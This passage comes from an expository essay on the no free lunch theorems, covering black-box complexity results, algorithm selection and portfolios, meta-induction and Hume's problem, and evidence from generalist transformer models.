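In the three-point example, if the three functions are equally likely, every deterministic algorithm that never revisits a point averages two evaluations, because the set of functions is closed under permutation. The black-box complexity is therefore exactly two, and here too the uniform average is only a tool for the proof.

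### A hidden target with no other signal

The same argument applies to needle-in-a-haystack functions on strings of n bits. The needle can be in any of 2^n places, so the complexity is (2^n + 1)/2.

Droste and colleagues found the same complexity for "trap" functions. The score of a string is the number of 1s in it, except that one hidden string scores 2n. Every other score is known in advance, so it reveals nothing about the hidden string. But a hill climber follows the scores to the string of all 1s and gets stuck there. Typical heuristics take far longer on these functions than random guessing.

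An easy problem can also become a needle problem if the score gives too little information. Suppose a company wants the shortest routes from a depot to 19 customers. A candidate is a tree of roads that links all 20 places, and its score is the total length of the 19 routes, or infinity if the tree includes a road that does not exist. If the existing roads form just one tree, only that tree has a finite score among the 20^18, or about 2.6 × 10^23, candidates. The survey *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) reports that 19 evaluations are enough if the score lists the 19 distances separately.

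### Counting correct bits

In the **OneMax** problem, the score is the number of positions at which a string matches a hidden target. A 1,000-bit string has 1,001 possible scores, so each evaluation provides at most log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10 bits of information. The target contains 1,000 bits, so any algorithm needs at least about 100 evaluations to find it.

Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi came close to this limit in 1963 while studying how to find counterfeit coins by weighing. Suppose any of four coins may be fake, and a scale shows how many fakes are on it. Weighing the coins separately takes four weighings, but three are enough if the first has coins 1, 2 and 4, the second has coins 1, 3 and 4, and the third has coins 2, 3 and 4. Coins 1, 2 and 3 each appear twice and coin 4 appears three times, so the sum of the three results is odd exactly when coin 4 is fake. If it is, subtracting 1 from each result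 gives the number of fakes in each pair of the other coins. If it isn't, the results already give those numbers. Either way, the three numbers determine which of the other coins are fake.

For long strings, randomly chosen queries overlap in a similarly useful way. Doerr reports a best upper bound of about 2n/log₂ n evaluations, or roughly 200 for 1,000 bits. The complexity lies between n/log₂ n and twice that, although both formulas are accurate only for large n. Random queries cannot reach the lower figure because most of their scores are close to n/2, and such predictable scores provide only about half the possible information.

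Common heuristics need many more evaluations. Local search flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change if the score improves. When k of the 1,000 bits are wrong, the chance of flipping a wrong one is k/1,000, so the next improvement takes 1,000/k evaluations on average. Summing these from k = 500 down to k = 1 gives about 6,800 evaluations.

The **(1+1) EA**, a very simple evolutionary algorithm, stores one string and makes one altered copy at a time, flipping each bit with probability 1/n. The copy replaces the string unless it is worse. When k bits are wrong, the probability that a copy corrects one of them and changes nothing else is about k/(1,000e), so the algorithm needs at most about 18,500 evaluations on average.

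The gap can be much wider for "jump" functions, which are like OneMax except that strings close to the target or to its exact opposite score 0. If strings with one or two wrong bits score 0, the (1+1) EA gets stuck at three wrong bits and has to flip all three at once, which takes on the order of n³ evaluations, or a billion for 1,000 bits. Yet Doerr reports the same upper bound as for OneMax, about 2n/log₂ n. Random strings almost never fall in the regions that score 0, so their scores still reveal the target.

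### Counting correct bits up to the first error

**LeadingOnes** scores a string by the number of correct bits before the first wrong one. If the target is 1001, the string 1011 scores 2. This score shows that the target begins with 100, but the last bit could still be 0 or 1.

The best strategy corrects the first wrong bit and fills the rest of the string at random. Each evaluation then reveals two new bits on average, one from the correction and one from random guesses that happen to be right. Droste and colleagues proved that this takes about n/2 evaluations, or 500 for 1,000 bits, and that no algorithm does substantially better. There are as many possible scores as in OneMax, but large gains are so rare that a score carries much less information on average.

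This strategy relies on knowing the order in which the score checks the bits. If the order is hidden, the algorithm also has to find which position comes next. Binary search does this in about log₂ n evaluations per position, or on the order of n log n in total. Doerr reports that randomized algorithms can reduce this to the order of n log log n, but deterministic ones cannot improve on n log n. The (1+1) EA needs on the order of n² evaluations whether or not the order is known, because it treats all positions alike.

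### When computation is free

These low figures assume that an algorithm can do any amount of calculation between evaluations. It can also have the right answers built in. If a class contains only one function, its black-box complexity is 1, because one of the possible algorithms evaluates the optimum first, even if nobody knows which algorithm that is. A benchmark suite of 25 fixed functions has a complexity of at most 13, since an algorithm could try their 25 optima in random order. Researchers therefore usually study classes in which the target can be any string.

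The maximum clique problem shows that a problem can have low black-box complexity and still be computationally hard, because black-box complexity counts only evaluations. Suppose a sociologist wants to find the largest group of people in a network of 100 who all know one another. The score of a group is its size if all its members know one another, and 0 otherwise. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

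A black-box algorithm can first evaluate all 4,950 pairs, which reveals the whole network. It then works out the largest group without further evaluations and uses its 4,951st evaluation on the answer. For n people, it needs n(n − 1)/2 + 1 evaluations. But if it checks every possible group of the 100 people at a billion groups per second, the calculation takes about 40 trillion years.

Droste and colleagues therefore regard the unrestricted model as useful mainly for lower bounds. If even an algorithm with unlimited computing time needs at least a million evaluations to solve a problem, so does any practical algorithm. A low complexity does not guarantee that a practical method exists.

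They also considered allowing only a polynomial amount of computation to choose each point. This rules out exhaustive search on the clique problem, unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms. It still allows an algorithm to reconstruct a problem through its evaluations and then apply a specialised method, which is not how general heuristics work. Doerr prefers to leave computing time out, because a limit on it would mix two measures, computing time and the number of evaluations.

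### Limits on memory and on scores

Most heuristics store only a few of the points they have evaluated. Droste and colleagues proposed a model with limited memory and conjectured that an algorithm that remembers only one string and its score needs on the order of n log n evaluations for OneMax. Doerr reports that later work disproved this by showing that one stored string is enough to solve OneMax in on the order of n/log n evaluations. The algorithm works out the target in blocks of about √n bits and writes earlier scores into positions of the string that it has not yet started to solve.

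On other classes, more memory greatly reduces the number of evaluations needed. Suppose the scores of two particular strings together reveal the target, but neither score does so alone. An algorithm that can store two strings needs at most three evaluations, while one that can store only one string needs exponentially many.

Other models limit what the algorithm learns from a score. In a **ranking-based** model, it learns only the order of the points it has evaluated, which is all that many heuristics use. In a **comparison-based** model, it learns only the order of the points in the current round of evaluations.

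How much an algorithm loses by using only rankings instead of exact scores depends on the class. For OneMax, rankings are enough to find the optimum in the order of n/log n evaluations. In BinaryValue, correct bits are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a single exact score reveals which bits are correct, and the best algorithm needs fewer than two evaluations on average. With rankings alone, every algorithm needs more than n − 1.

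### Unbiased search

*Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* (Lehre and Witt, 2010) restricts how an algorithm makes new candidates. The algorithm must start with a random string and produce every later one by altering earlier strings. The alteration rule must be **unbiased**, meaning it treats all positions alike and treats 0 and 1 alike. The algorithm sees the scores but not the strings. Lehre and Witt argue that the encoding of a problem is often arbitrary. An engineer could write "high temperature" as 0 or as 1, and this choice should not affect how well the search works.

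If an algorithm makes each new string from only one parent, it can choose only how many bits to flip, and it flips that many at random. Lehre and Witt proved that every such algorithm needs at least on the order of n log n evaluations on any function with a single optimum. Near the optimum, few bits are wrong, so a random flip seldom corrects one, and flipping many bits usually introduces more errors than it corrects.

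The bound holds even when the class contains only one function, because an algorithm that cannot single out individual bits cannot go straight to an optimum. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) points out that the bound also matches the performance of local search and the (1+1) EA on OneMax. For LeadingOnes, Lehre and Witt proved a lower bound of order n², which the (1+1) EA also matches.

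Combining two parents can be faster. For OneMax, one such algorithm starts with a random string and its opposite. Wherever the two strings differ, exactly one has the correct bit. At each step, the algorithm picks one of these positions and one of the strings at random, and copies the other string's bit at that position into the chosen string. It keeps the change only if the score rises, in which case both strings are now correct at that position. Half of the steps succeed on average, so about 2n evaluations are enough.

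| Search method for OneMax with 1,000 bits | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Best unrestricted algorithm | roughly 100 to 200 |
| Two parents, as above | about 2,000 |
| Local search, one random flip | about 6,800 |
| (1+1) EA | at most about 18,500 |

*Faster Black-Box Algorithms Through Higher Arity Operators* (2010) notes that allowing more parents can never raise the complexity. With no limit on the number of parents, the complexity falls to the unrestricted value.

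The unbiased model is more realistic than the unrestricted one, but it excludes some practical methods, such as the standard one-point crossover of genetic algorithms. This operator cuts two strings at the same place and swaps their ends, so it treats neighbouring positions differently from distant ones. The unbiased model also shares the unrestricted model's problem of not counting the computation done between evaluations. Doerr reports that researchers have found small polynomial bounds for NP-hard problems in most of the restricted models.

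### Results from 2026

In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) had language models design black-box algorithms and prove bounds on their expected number of evaluations. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verified each step. Lehre did not compare the algorithms experimentally. Of 15 runs with leading models, 12 produced a complete proof, and nine of these gave polynomial bounds without relying on computation that the evaluation count leaves out.

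One problem, CycleUncover, was new. Its n bits stand for points arranged in a ring in a hidden order, and a 1 means the point is selected. If n is even, a string scores 1 for each selected point, plus a bonus of n if no two selected points are neighbours. Selecting every second point gives the highest score. A random string almost certainly selects some neighbours, so the (1+1) EA raises its score by selecting more points, which leads it away from the bonus. Lehre proved that the algorithm needs exponentially many evaluations.

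The algorithm the model designed instead tests pairs of points. Two neighbours score 2, while any other pair scores n + 2. The algorithm uses this difference to trace the ring point by point, then selects every second point. Its proven bound is on the order of n² evaluations.

Two other runs relied on computation that the evaluation count leaves out, as in the clique example. The task was to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. The algorithms tested pairs of points to find the links, then calculated the answer without further evaluations. The Lean proofs do not include a procedure for that calculation.

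These proofs guarantee that the bounds are true but not that they are tight. For OneMax, a model proved an upper bound of order n³ for a variant of the (1+1) EA that needs only on the order of n log n evaluations. The bound was loose partly because Lehre's system allowed only a simplified method of proof.

*The program is still there* (2026), a preprint on searching for programs, claims a lower bound for every algorithm that sees only scores. The bound depends on "coupling width", a property of the graph that records which parts of a candidate interact in its score. If the proof is correct, it would relate difficulty to the problem's structure without any unproven assumption about computation.

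### Choosing the class

This theory is consistent with the no free lunch theorems for the class of all functions on n-bit strings, where no algorithm can offer a better guarantee than random search. The class includes the needle functions, so its complexity is at least 2^(n−1) + 1/2, and trying the strings in random order needs at most that many evaluations on average.

Black-box complexity measures how hard a narrower class of problems is and how far an algorithm falls short of the best possible performance on it. The No Free Lunch theorems do not provide this information. A large gap may mean that the algorithm has a weakness or that the model is unrealistic. Doerr describes a genetic algorithm that came out of this research and argues that such work can lead to heuristics provably faster than standard ones.

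The results still depend on the choice of class. The class of functions with at most two peaks is not closed under permutation, but it has the same black-box complexity as the class of all functions because it includes the traps. Black-box complexity is a worst-case measure, so traps count fully even if engineers almost never meet one. An engineer can get a lower figure by choosing a class without traps, but she needs evidence from outside the theory that her problems belong to it.

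## Choosing and combining algorithms

An engineer who cannot tell which class her problem belongs to can still measure some of its features and choose an algorithm to suit them. She can also run several algorithms side by side or combine their predictions. A method that uses several algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the no free lunch theorems still apply to it.

### Choosing by features

Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a report that appeared in print in 1976, set out the general task. A selector measures features of a problem instance, such as its size. A selection mapping turns these features into a choice of algorithm, and a performance measure scores that algorithm on the instance. In the definition that a research network gives in COSEAL's *Algorithm Selection*, the aim is to find the mapping s with the best expected performance,

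E[m(x, s(x))],

where m is the performance measure and the instance x comes from a distribution D. This distribution is a prior over problems, so a selector only has to suit the problems its user expects. Even that can be too much to ask of a program. The survey *Algorithm Selection for Search* cites a proof by Guo that the selection problem is undecidable in general.

The best-known early success was SATzilla, a selector for the satisfiability problem (SAT). A SAT solver determines whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Different solvers are fastest on different formulas. SATzilla uses models of past performance to predict how well each solver will do on a new formula, and chooses a solver accordingly (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011, *SATzilla*). It won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition.

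In *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, Nikolić (2011) found SATzilla hard to understand and modify, and proposed choosing a solver by how well it had performed on the most similar training formulas. Better selection could still bring large gains. In one track of the 2014 competition, the best of 35 solvers solved 77 per cent of 300 formulas, while choosing the best solver for each formula would have solved 92 per cent.

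### Selection in 2025 and 2026

van Stein and colleagues trace how researchers went from selecting algorithms to generating them. Since 2023, several systems have used language models to write new optimization programs, test them on benchmarks and vary the best ones. van Stein and colleagues complain that these systems rarely reveal why a program works. They want researchers to link each part of a program to measurable features of the problems on which it helps, so that the results can guide selection on new problems.

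In *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?*, Ganguly and Menzies (2026) tested how well selection works in software engineering, where evaluating one configuration may require building and running a whole program. They ran 20 optimizers on 106 tasks, with budgets of 30, 50, 100 and 200 evaluations, and repeated each run 20 times. To keep the study feasible, they took the scores from a model fitted to recorded data. It still took about 14,000 hours of processor time.

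| Evaluations | Overall winner | Median share of the gap closed | Tasks on which the lookup table tied or won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | EZR | 31% | 81% |
| 50 | EZR | 42% | 72% |
| 100 | Differential evolution | 52% | 71% |
| 200 | Differential evolution | 75% | 73% |

The gap is the difference in performance between random search and the best achievable setting. EZR tests configurations near the boundary between the best ones found so far and the rest. Differential evolution makes a new candidate by adding the scaled difference between two candidates to a third. On 58 per cent of tasks, the best optimizer changed at least once as the budget grew.

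Most head-to-head comparisons ended in a statistical tie. Ganguly and Menzies think this fits the no free lunch theorem, but the theorem would also predict a tie with random search, which the winners beat.

They then tried to predict the winner for a new task. A model that used statistical features of 100 sampled configurations identified the best family of optimizers only 44 per cent of the time. They judged that a simple lookup table did better. It recommends an optimizer based on the budget, the type of search space and whether there is more than one objective. On tasks that were not used to build the table, its choice tied with or beat a "hindsight oracle" 74 per cent of the time.

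These two percentages are not comparable, because one counts correct predictions and the other counts ties as successes. The oracle was also the single optimizer that performed best overall on the held-out tasks, rather than the best one for each task. When most optimizers tie, matching it on three tasks out of four is a modest achievement. Using the table takes little computation, but the study does not show that it comes close to perfect selection.

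### A selector is also an algorithm

A selector that gets its features by evaluating points is itself a search algorithm under the original definition, because the points and values it has recorded determine which point it evaluates next. The adaptive algorithm in the three-point example works this way, using the value at B as its feature. Both it and the fixed order take a total of 11 evaluations to find a 1 across the seven functions that have one.

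Suppose a selector were given the value at A without evaluating A. It would start at A if the value were 1, and otherwise try B and then C, which takes eight evaluations in total. If it has to evaluate A to get the value, it needs one more evaluation on each of the three functions with a 0 at A, and the total is 11 again.

A selector can compute some features of a SAT formula, such as the number of variables, without testing any assignment, so the theorem for black-box search does not apply to a choice based on those features. However, SATzilla had to learn from past formulas which features favour which solver, and the theorem for learning from examples applies to that step.

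### What past problems reveal about the next one

**Meta-learning** means learning from earlier problems how to solve new ones. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a no free lunch theorem for it by treating a series of problems as one large problem.

Suppose there are N problems, each a function from n inputs to k labels, so there are k^n possible functions. If we number these functions, a series of problems becomes a function that assigns one of k^n numbers to each position from 1 to N. The earlier count for learning from examples then applies, with positions as inputs and numbers as labels. After the learner has seen m complete problems, k^(n(N−m)) series are consistent with them, and each possible next function occurs in k^(n(N−m−1)) of those series. If every series is equally likely, each possible next function has probability 1/k^n, whatever the earlier ones were.

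A baker has 100 ovens, each with one of 1,771,561 possible sets of scores. Even if she has tested every setting on 99 of them and hill climbing did well on all 99, every set of scores is still equally likely for the last oven, so she has no reason to use hill climbing on it.

In 2005, Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost responded to this kind of argument by saying that meta-learning needs only an assumption scientists already make. Their "weak assumption of machine learning" is that the process that presents us with problems does not make all functions equally likely. In lecture slides, Sterkenburg gives this as an example of the view that the universe's structure happens to match our biases.

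Taken literally, the weak assumption is too weak, because an unspecified departure from uniformity does not favour any particular algorithm. Meta-learning also requires future problems to come from the same process as past ones. The record then shows which algorithms suit that process. If the problems are independent draws from one distribution and scores range from 0 to 1, choosing the algorithm with the best average on m past problems gives an expected score at most

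√(ln k / 2m)

below that of the best of k algorithms. With 20 algorithms and 106 problems, this is about 12 percentage points. Liu and Guyon (2021), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, make the same assumption of independent draws and ask when recommending an algorithm can benefit from past tasks, even with unlimited training data. If all the algorithms have the same average performance, for example, a record of averages is no help.

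Scientists assume that the processes they study will continue, so Giraud-Carrier and Provost are right that meta-learning needs no unusual assumption. Their reply does not solve Hume's problem of induction, however, because it does not justify assuming that those processes will continue.

### Searching for an algorithm

A **hyper-heuristic** searches among algorithms instead of solutions. Poli and Graff (2009) argue in *There Is a Free Lunch for Hyper-Heuristics, Genetic Programming and Computer Scientists* that some hyper-heuristics can be better than others even though the algorithms they choose from perform equally well on average.

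For example, suppose exactly one of the points A, B and C has the value 1, and a hyper-heuristic is looking for the fixed order that finds it soonest. Of the six possible orders, two find it in one evaluation, two in two and two in three. These counts could be assigned to the orders in 90 ways, but only three of those assignments can occur, one for each position of the 1. The set of possible assignments is therefore not closed under permutation.

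A hyper-heuristic that tests the orders ABC, BCA and CAB finds a best order after two tests on average, because each order starts at a different point. One that tests all six orders alphabetically needs three tests on average. The first one loses this advantage if we count the points evaluated instead of the tests, because the first test already finds the point with value 1.

Hyper-heuristics are useful when the algorithm they find can be reused. An engineer might spend a month searching for an algorithm that works on her training problems and then run it on new ones. The free lunch can make her search more productive, but the algorithm's success on the new problems depends on how closely they resemble the training problems.

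In *Free lunches for function and program induction*, Poli, Graff Guerrero and McPhee (2009) reach a similar conclusion about algorithms that search for functions or programs. For the task of fitting a function to data points, they call the conditions for a free lunch "extremely restrictive".

### Running algorithms in turn

A **portfolio** can avoid predicting which algorithm will work best by running several in turn, one step each, until one finds a solution. If the fastest of k algorithms needs t steps, the portfolio needs at most kt steps. This bound holds for every problem where a program can recognise a solution.

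Alternating between two algorithms can reduce the average running time even though each one runs more slowly. Suppose two solvers each take one minute on half of all formulas and 1,000 minutes on the other half, and they are slow on different halves. Either solver alone averages about 500 minutes. Alternating between them in short steps, and stopping when either finishes, takes at most two minutes on every formula.

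A portfolio that divides its time equally among 35 solvers can take up to 35 times as long as the best solver, a delay that a good selector would avoid. An engineer can combine the two approaches by giving half of the computing time to the selected solver and half to the portfolio. The combination takes at most twice as long as the selected solver alone, and at most 70 times as long as the best solver.

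Choosing or combining algorithms does not change average performance when all black-box problems are weighted equally. If the algorithms in a portfolio share a record of the points they have tried and skip those points, the portfolio is itself a search algorithm that never revisits a point, so it has the same average performance as its members.

Leonid Levin's **universal search**, published in 1973, extends the portfolio to every possible program. There are infinitely many, so they cannot have equal shares of the computing time. A program of ℓ bits instead gets a share of 2^−ℓ. The shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. If an ℓ-bit program can produce an answer, and a checker can confirm it, in t steps altogether, universal search takes at most about

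2^ℓ × t

steps. This factor does not grow with the size of the problem, so on large problems universal search is as fast as any particular program, apart from a constant factor. For a 100-bit program, however, the factor is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A task that the program could finish in a microsecond might take universal search 40 quadrillion years.

Universal search also gains nothing on a typical patternless function. Suppose there are 2^20 candidates and a checker can recognise the best one. The best candidate is usually an irregular string, so the shortest program that prints it is at least about 20 bits long. The factor is then at least about a million, which is roughly the number of checks needed to try every candidate.

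### Combining predictions

Predictors can be combined before any of them finishes. Suppose ten forecasters each give a probability of rain every day, and a learner combines their forecasts into its own. The loss is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. **Regret** is the learner's total loss minus that of the best forecaster in hindsight. *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction* sets the goal of making regret per round approach zero.

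Always copying the forecaster with the best record does not achieve this. Suppose two forecasters make only definite predictions, and the first is wrong on odd days and the second on even days. A learner who copies the one with the better record, and copies the first when they are tied, is wrong every day, although each forecaster is right half the time.

The **multiplicative weights** method avoids this problem by averaging all the forecasts. It gives a forecaster with total loss L_i a weight proportional to e^(−ηL_i), where η controls how quickly the weights change. The proof of its guarantee tracks the sum of these weights, W, which starts at k for k forecasters. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz (2018) state that such results require the loss to lie between 0 and 1 and the loss of an averaged forecast to be no higher than the average of the losses.

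Under these conditions, each round with a learner's loss of c changes ln W by at most −ηc + η²/8. After T rounds, if the learner's total loss is L, ln W is therefore at most ln k − ηL + Tη²/8. It is also at least −ηL_best, because the best forecaster's weight is part of the sum. Combining the two gives

L − L_best ≤ (ln k)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln k / T), where it equals √(T ln k / 2). With 10 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 107, or 1.07 per cent per round. Over a million rounds, the bound per round falls to about 0.11 per cent. *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016) proves that an adversary can force this method's regret to reach the bound.

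The extra loss is even smaller for log loss. Ebtekar and colleagues' general bound implies that an equal mixture of ten predictors has a total loss at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, higher than that of the best one, however many rounds there are.

### Why the guarantee is compatible with no free lunch

The regret bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, but the learner has no advantage when losses are averaged uniformly over all sequences. If rain and no rain are equally likely each day, whatever happened before, any forecast has an expected loss of 1/2. The learner and each forecaster therefore have the same expected total loss over 10,000 days, which is 5,000.

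One forecaster will still finish ahead by luck. If all ten make definite predictions and their mistakes are independent, the best one's total loss averages about 4,923. The learner's regret then averages about 77, which is within the bound.

If one forecaster is right on 90 per cent of days, the learner's total loss is at most 1,107, far below 5,000. Under the uniform average, however, the chance that any of the ten forecasters is this accurate is less than one in 10^1,500. Sequences with such an accurate forecaster therefore contribute almost nothing to the average, although combining forecasts is most useful on them.

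### Meta-induction and Hume's problem

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz bases a reply to Hume on these guarantees. He calls the strategy of weighting methods by their past success **meta-induction**. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) first shows mathematically that meta-induction is optimal among the methods a person can access. He then argues that ordinary induction's better record gives a meta-inductivist a reason to use it.

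Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts the regret guarantees but denies that they solve Hume's problem of induction. The no free lunch theorems concern each algorithm's performance in isolation, whereas regret compares two algorithms on the same sequence. Wolpert treats the guarantees as examples of head-to-head minimax distinctions, which he argues give no reason to prefer one algorithm over another under the usual forms of Bayesian decision theory. He also thinks the guarantees have little bearing on actual science, because scientists do not switch theories after every observation.

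Wolpert raises another objection to the claim that meta-induction succeeds whenever any method does. Suppose one candidate always predicts the more common label in the training data and the other always predicts the less common one. Cross-validation and its reverse choose opposite candidates, so their error rates add up to 100 per cent. The reverse method is always wrong when all labels are the same. By the no free lunch theorem, it must beat chance under some other prior, where cross-validation does worse than chance.

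In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) replies that this is correct but assumes that the meta-inductivist cannot access the reverse method. If she can, she adds it to her list, and her success approaches that of the reverse method wherever that method does best. Adding an eleventh forecaster raises the bound over 10,000 rounds only from about 107 to 110.

Schurz also argues that the uniform prior is the wrong test, because it gives zero probability to the infinite sequences on which meta-induction does better than inferior methods. He accepts a small short-run regret in return for high success in regular environments and protection against heavy losses in others.

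Wolpert is right that low worst-case regret does not by itself minimize expected loss, but it is hard to find a prior that makes the guarantee worthless. If one of ten forecasters is right 90 per cent of the time and the others half the time, multiplicative weights has an expected loss about 3,500 lower than picking a forecaster at random. On any sequence, its expected loss is at most 107 higher than that of the random pick. If these were the only two possibilities, a person would have to consider the unfavourable sequence more than 30 times as likely as the favourable one to prefer the random pick.

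Schurz's guarantee never covers every method that a computer could run, because every computable predictor has a counterpart that makes the opposite predictions. Adding this counterpart to the list of methods produces a new combined predictor, which has its own counterpart.

Schurz's second step also needs a premise that mathematics cannot prove, that induction has been more successful than its rivals so far. As Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Schurz avoids Hume's charge of circularity by justifying the use of track records separately. That justification shows that relying on track records will perform close to the best available method, but that method may start to fail tomorrow.

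## What generalist AI models show about no free lunch

Choosing an algorithm for each problem is worthwhile only if different problems favour different algorithms, but machine learning has moved towards using one design for nearly everything. Programs for images and text once had little in common, but most leading models for both now use the **transformer**, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A generalist model is trained for many tasks, while a specialist is trained or adapted for a single domain. Some researchers cite the success of generalists as a reason to disregard the no free lunch theorems, while others, including Yann LeCun and his co-authors, cite the theorems to argue for specialization.

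### What success on many tasks can test

The success of generalist AI models cannot refute the no free lunch theorems, which are mathematically proven. Even if a model did well on every task people gave it, its average over all possible functions would be no better than random guessing, because those tasks would be a negligible share of the functions. Its success would only be evidence that the tasks people care about are unlike typical functions.

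Suppose a data set has 100,000 yes-or-no labels, and a trained model makes it possible to store them in fewer than 50,000 bits, including the bits that describe the model. Fewer than one in 2^50,000 sets of labels can be shortened this much, by the counting argument for strings, so uniform randomness is not a plausible explanation for the labels.

If one learner succeeds on two tasks that seem unrelated, the tasks probably share some structure that its inductive bias fits. Its success does not show what that structure is, and another learner might still do better on each task.

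### One bias for unrelated data

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that most real data sets have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks favour functions of low complexity, much as a learner with the universal prior would. One network design could therefore suit many kinds of data.

The first experiment used trained networks to compress labels. A standard coding method can store each label in about as many bits as the network's log loss on it. The total also includes a compressed copy of the network. For most of the tables tested, and for two collections of small photographs, this total was far below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly.

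A second experiment gave image networks a kind of data they were not designed for, tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages. Each column of a table became one pixel of a small image. Neighbouring pixels in such an image have no special relationship, so a convolutional network's built-in search for local patterns does not help. The networks still predicted the labels well.

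To explain this, Goldblum and colleagues used a bound on the error rate. If K is the length of the compressed network in bits, n is the number of examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails, then

error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits, a million examples and a δ of 5 per cent, the last term is about 5.9 percentage points. On the tables, the bounds were close to the networks' actual error rates on new data, so the networks' short descriptions account for most of their success. The bounds do not show that the networks did as well as a method designed for tables.

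In their third experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested language models on number sequences generated from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 assigned simple sequences higher probability than smaller versions did.

GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, so they also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. Each model generated a sequence of ten 0s and 1s. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, which is 1 for 0000000000 and 2 for 0101010101. Even the untrained models produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and the bias was stronger in trained models.

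The test covers only a narrow kind of simplicity, the repetition of a block. A sequence that lists the whole numbers in binary has a short program but no repeating block, so the test does not show that an untrained model favours that sequence.

### One learner for small and large data sets

Engineers often choose a small network when they have few examples and a large one when they have many. Goldblum and colleagues argue that one learner can serve both cases if it can represent complicated functions but is penalized for using them. They fitted a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grew with the square of each term's degree. It performed about as well as, or better than, a low-degree polynomial on small samples and a high-degree one on large samples.

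They then combined GoogLeNet, a smaller image network that does better on the small photograph collections, with a large vision transformer that does better on ImageNet, a much bigger collection. They weighted the transformer's prediction by c and GoogLeNet's by 1 − c, and added a penalty proportional to c² to discourage use of the transformer unless it improved the fit. The combination did about as well as the better network on each collection.

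Combining the two networks removes the need to choose between them by hand, but the combined learner contains both and has to train both. It is closer to a small portfolio than to one network with a general bias. The data were also limited to photographs.

Automatic selection can also work with far more candidates. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that someone who picks whichever of 100 million models does best on 20,000 test examples can be 99 per cent sure that that model's error rate on new data is less than 3.4 percentage points higher than on those examples. They accept that training so many models would be impractical.

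They conclude that there is a valid debate about inductive biases but that "the no free lunch theorems should play no part" in it. Their results justify rejecting the uniform average for the data they studied, but are weaker evidence that low complexity makes a problem suitable for a neural network, because some very simple functions are hard for transformers to learn.

### Tuning a transformer to one task

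Copying a string takes a very short program, but a transformer that learns to copy strings of up to ten symbols can fail completely on longer ones. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it cannot run many simple algorithms that would give the right answer on new cases.

*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how far the standard transformer design is from the best one for a given task. Most of a transformer's calculations are weighted sums, with a few fixed non-linear functions applied between them. One of these functions, GeLU, adjusts each number separately. Another, softmax, helps determine how much each part of the input influences the others. Teney and colleagues replaced these functions with adjustable curves made of straight segments.

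The method has two stages. In the first, several networks with different random starting weights train in parallel and share the same curves. The weights adapt to most of the training data, while the curves adapt to a held-back portion, such as 20 per cent. This discourages curves that work only with one set of weights. In the second stage, the curves are fixed and a new network trains from scratch on the same task or a different one. Its performance on a different task indicates whether the two tasks need similar biases.

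The first tests used eight small algorithmic tasks, including four-digit addition, matching parentheses and copying. On addition and nested arithmetic, networks with tuned curves learned two to three times faster than standard transformers. On several tasks, results varied much less from one random start to another. On copying, tuned curves improved accuracy on strings longer than those in the training data but did not solve the problem.

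These gains rarely transferred to other tasks. Curves tuned for addition also helped when the digits were reversed, but many of the tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they weren't tuned for.

The no free lunch theorems do not require the apparent trade-off in these results, because eight algorithmic tasks are very different from the set of all functions. A single design might do well on all eight. Teney and colleagues tuned each design to only one task, and they suggest tuning on several at once as a next step.

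The gains were smaller on language. On a collection of simple children's stories, tuning improved next-word prediction accuracy for 11 of the 12 network sizes, with changes ranging from −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points. Gains were relatively larger on computer code. A design tuned on one collection of text or code usually worked about as well on the others.

This supports a limited version of Goldblum and colleagues' claim. English and computer code seem to share structure that the standard transformer fits well, while arithmetic and copying benefit from different biases. But the networks were very small by current standards, and Teney and colleagues accept that the differences may disappear with more data.

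### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

A model can also succeed on a large family of problems without learning the law that generates them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, called an **inductive bias probe**. Following the no free lunch theorem, the probe uses a learner's predictions beyond its data as evidence of its bias.

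The probe fine-tunes a model on many small data sets in which the labels depend on an underlying state, such as the positions, velocities and masses of two bodies. It then checks whether the model's predictions for new inputs also depend on that state.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

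m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

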